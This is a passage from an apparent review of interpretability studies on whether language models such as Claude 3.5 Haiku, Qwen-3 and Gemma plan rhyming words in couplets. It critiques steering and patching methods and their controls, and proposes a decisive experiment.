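Attribution graphs take the original run's attention patterns as given and don't explain them, even though attention carries the rhyme from one line to the next. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show the key step, which is that Haiku picked out this word because it had followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues say this gap made their graphs essentially useless in many cases.

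In a couplet, a representation at the line break could supply the rhyme word. Something later in the line could also make the model attend to that representation at the right moment, as the line-ending features in Qwen-3 do, but a graph with fixed attention would leave this out. Lindsey and colleagues report a similar gap in a task about opposites, where Haiku's antonym features seem to help turn "small" into "large" by changing what attention heads attend to, which the graph couldn't represent.

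Fixed attention can also distort the results of an intervention. Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation experiments keep attention patterns as they were in the unmodified run. If researchers suppress "rabbit" at the line break, a model running normally might attend more to "grab it" and find another rhyme there. Fixed attention prevents this, so the experiment would overstate how much the model depends on the line break.

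Lindsey and colleagues used the same patching technique, so attention copied from an earlier run could have affected their tests on a line already written as far as "starving". This was presumably less of a problem when Haiku wrote the whole line again, because the new words had no earlier run to copy attention from. Maar and colleagues' steering experiments avoid the problem, since their models generate text normally after the vector is added.

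### Steering beyond the normal range

Researchers suppressed rhyme features by setting them to minus ten times their normal value in Haiku and minus three times in Qwen-3. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of intervention strengths somewhat ad hoc, and suspect they need high strengths because their interventions capture only part of the mechanism.

Some simple arithmetic shows why incomplete features would call for this. Suppose the features capture a fraction f of the model's representation of "rabbit", and the rest is in error terms or in features nobody identified. Multiplying the captured part by m leaves this share of the original:

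m·f + (1 − f)

If the features capture a fraction f of the representation and f is a quarter, setting them to zero leaves three quarters of the representation intact. Removing all of it requires multiplying the features by m = −(1 − f)/f, which is −3 when f is 1/4 and −10 when f is 1/11. (This assumes that the captured and missing parts point in the same direction.) If the features capture more than the fraction used to choose m, the intervention overshoots and pushes the model away from "rabbit" instead of just removing it. A transcoder feature is never negative in an ordinary run, so we can't infer from the model's normal behaviour what such a push should do.

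Injecting a feature at high strength can also switch on a mechanism that is normally off. Suppose a later feature activates only when its input exceeds 1, and "green" at normal strength contributes 0.2, which is too little to activate it. At seven times that strength, the input is 1.4, so the later feature activates and the line may change to suit "green". The connection is real, but it would play no part in how the model writes without the injection.

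Another experiment on Haiku shows that the strength of an intervention can matter in this way. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym", and Haiku then gave synonyms in English, French and Chinese. They set the new features to six times their normal activation. The switch occurred only above about four times, so a test at normal strength would have shown no effect. The threshold was similar in all three languages, which suggests a shared mechanism.

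### Controls for strong interventions

In the task on "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen's comparison with random features helps rule out general damage to the model as the explanation for their results. Their suppression test for that task is also unusually clean, because it sets features to zero, which is an ordinary value for a sparse feature.

A random feature may have less effect because it writes a shorter vector, so a fair comparison must also match the size of the change. Even then, the random feature's effect may not be close to zero, as happened with random directions in the Sokoban experiments.

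Lindsey and colleagues' position-by-position test is a different kind of matched control, since the intervention's strength alone can't explain why it worked only at the line break. Repeating the test on many poems, with several injected words, would be much more convincing than another high success rate for "green".

Steering vectors made from averages have a natural scale, because adding the full difference between two averages moves a typical activation from one group to the other. Maar and colleagues say a multiplier of 1 often worked, but they chose 1.5 because it was more consistent. They needed to exaggerate the difference much less than the feature experiments did. However, an average over 85 lines may not resemble the activation from any single line.

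Patching in activations from natural runs avoids exaggeration. *Where's the Plan?* replaces the "fright" activation with one recorded while the model read an actual line about fear. The combination is still unnatural because the rest of the prompt describes fright, and Ma and Rui note that a full swap can bring in conflicting context. Transferring only the outputs of five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B reduces this problem and still produces most of the effect.

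The test used by Nainani and colleagues is more open to false positives. Their criterion of precursor influence accepts suppression of any strength, and in one programming case that they classified as ambiguous, the steering coefficient was −80. Almost any strong disturbance early in a text changes the words that follow, and often removes the target too. Measuring how often equally strong, unrelated features pass the test would show how many of their 13 planning labels to expect by chance.

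Researchers also choose where to intervene. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, and Maar and colleagues did much the same. This tends to inflate the measured effect. Researchers could avoid the problem by choosing the layer on one set of poems and measuring the effect on another.

### A feature for a word and a plan to write it

Even a well-controlled intervention does not establish what the changed feature represents. The "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues injected came from a separate poem, and it activates on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. The features for "rabbit" and "accountant" are similarly general.

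This doesn't rule out a plan. Someone who plans to end a line with "rabbit" presumably uses the same concept of a rabbit as when reading about one. Whether the representation serves as a plan depends on how the model uses it, and the word's position in the line is useful evidence. If "green" were only a topic, it should become more likely anywhere in the line, whereas a target should come at the end. When Lindsey and colleagues injected a word into other poems, Haiku usually put it at the end of the line, even though this broke the rhyme, so a target seems more likely.

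The injection could still have worked partly by setting a topic, because lines often end on a prominent word. One could test this by titling each poem "Green" without changing any activations. If Haiku then ended its lines with "green" about as often as it did after the injection, the experiment would be poor evidence that the model plans toward a target word.

The labels researchers give features can be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they could check every feature against all the sums of two numbers below 100, and they found that they had mislabelled several when they relied only on examples of text. The text that followed in those examples had led them to label one as a feature of sums ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers could make the same mistake with a feature that responds to contexts in which "rabbit"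 often comes next, and poems don't allow such a thorough check.

Features can also be narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A "say rabbit" feature from one poem might therefore be inactive in another poem where Haiku is about to write the same word. Searching for known features would then make planning look rarer than it is.

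A planning feature need not account for most of the influence on a model's output. In Hanna and Ameisen's article task, the planning features accounted for only a small share. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the rest comes from features that signal that an article should come next and promote both "a" and "an". If so, the planned noun would determine which of the two the model writes, but would not be the main reason it writes an article.

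### Five studies of rhyming compared

The table gives the researchers' own verdicts on couplets.

| Study | Models | Main test | What counts as planning | Sample | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress or inject word features | No formal definition; an early word representation shapes the line | One couplet in detail, 25 poems for injection | Yes | Yes |
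| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Search for word features and suppress them | One feature must affect the next word, a middle word and the target | The carrot couplet | No evidence | No evidence |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Steer at one token; regenerate the last word | Early activations encode properties of the later word and affect the words before it | 200 test lines, 50 completions of each | Yes, in all | Yes, in all |
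| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Trace and steer rhyme features | A representation causes both the later word and wording that suits it | 985 first lines, up to 100 graphs per model | Yes, in the larger models | Little or none |
| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 models, up to 70B | Probe and patch activations | Swapping an activation redirects the rhyme | Five pairs of prompts, 20 completions per pair | At the line break, only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |

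### Disagreements that come from definitions and tests

The two papers whose headline claims conflict most sharply report largely compatible results. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, while Ma and Rui find an active planning site at the line break in only one model. Both teams could usually change the rhyme by intervening at the last word of the first line, and both could do so at the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues also succeeded at the line break in Gemma-2-9B, which comes from a model family that Ma and Rui didn't test. Taken literally, Ma and Rui's definition would also make the last word a planning site in most of their models, but they reserve their main conclusion for the line break because the last word already contains the rhyme sound.

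A difference in definitions could also explain why Nainani and colleagues found no planning in Gemma-2-2B, while Maar and colleagues found it even in models with 1 billion parameters. Nainani and colleagues looked for features that promote the exact word "habit". If a model stored only a sound, and that sound slightly influenced its wording, the model would fail this test but pass the one Maar and colleagues used.

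The disagreement about backward planning in Qwen-3 depends more on the test, especially on whether the first line stayed in the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen's results for the 8B and 14B models leaned slightly towards backward planning. These models were somewhat better at reaching the new rhyme from the steered wording, and somewhat worse at returning to the old one. The conflicting answers, "yes" and "little or none", may therefore describe nearly the same behaviour.

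### Differences between models

Size may account for the contrast between Gemma-2-2B and Haiku on the carrot couplet, since evidence of planning generally grows with size within a model family. But size can't explain why changing the line break redirects the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B and not in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Training data and architectural details also differ between these families, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

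The hardest disagreement to settle is between the findings on Haiku and Qwen-3. Haiku represented particular words at the line break, while Qwen-3 mostly retrieved sounds partway through the second line. The models may work differently, or the tools may account for some of the contrast. Researchers studied Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder and Qwen-3 with single-layer ones, and each kind misses different things. The evidence for Haiku comes from a few closely examined interventions, and the evidence for Qwen-3 from averages over hundreds of couplets. Until someone runs the same test on both, we can't tell how much the models actually differ.

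### What a decisive experiment would measure

The most useful experiment would change the planned word while keeping the rhyme sound the same. Maar and colleagues came closest when they steered between "night" and "light", though on a single test line. A stronger version would use many first lines that all end in "-ight" words, including some for which the model usually ends its second line with "night" and others for which it usually chooses "light". Researchers would patch the line-break activation from a "night" line into a "light" line at its natural strength, then let the model write the whole second line with its attention free to change.

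The share of lines that now end in "night" would measure forward planning. To measure backward planning, researchers would delete the last word of each new line, remove the first line of the couplet, and compute

S = ln [ p("night") / p("light") ]

where p is the probability the model gives each word as the next one. They would then compare S for lines written with and without the patch. If the odds of "night" against "light" rose from 1:2 to 2:1, S would rise by ln 4, or about 1.4. The comparison has to include every patched line. Keeping only those that ended in "night" would select for wording that suits it, even if the patch had done nothing to the wording.

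The possible explanations predict different results:

- If the line break holds only a remembered sound, neither measure should change, because both lines have the same sound.
- If it holds a chosen word that the model uses only at the end, more lines should end in "night" but S should stay about the same.
- If the model also writes towards that word, both measures should rise.

A "night" line may also carry a topic, such as darkness, which could raise both measures without any plan. The experiment would therefore need a second set of donor lines that are about darkness but usually lead the model to end the next line with "light". If patching from these lines produced "night" just as often, the topic would explain the result. Patching from a different line that also leads to "light" would show how much the swap itself disturbs the model, and patching at other positions would show whether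 the effect is specific to the line break.

The sample has to be much larger than in past patching experiments. Ma and Rui's five pairs of prompts gave an interval of about 15 percentage points on either side of their main result. Uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, so 100 similar pairs would narrow the interval to about 3.4 points on either side (15/√20).

A null result at the line break wouldn't rule out a plan stored somewhere else. Researchers would have to repeat the swap at the last word of the first line, and at several positions together. The last word is harder to test because replacing its activation in an early layer can amount to changing the input word. Swapping only in later layers would help avoid this, and so would using donor lines that end in the same word but lead to different rhymes.

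Gemma-3-27B is the obvious model to start with, and Llama-3.1-70B would make a good comparison. Only Anthropic could run the experiment on Claude Haiku, and ideally the test would include the poems in which its researchers found no planned word.
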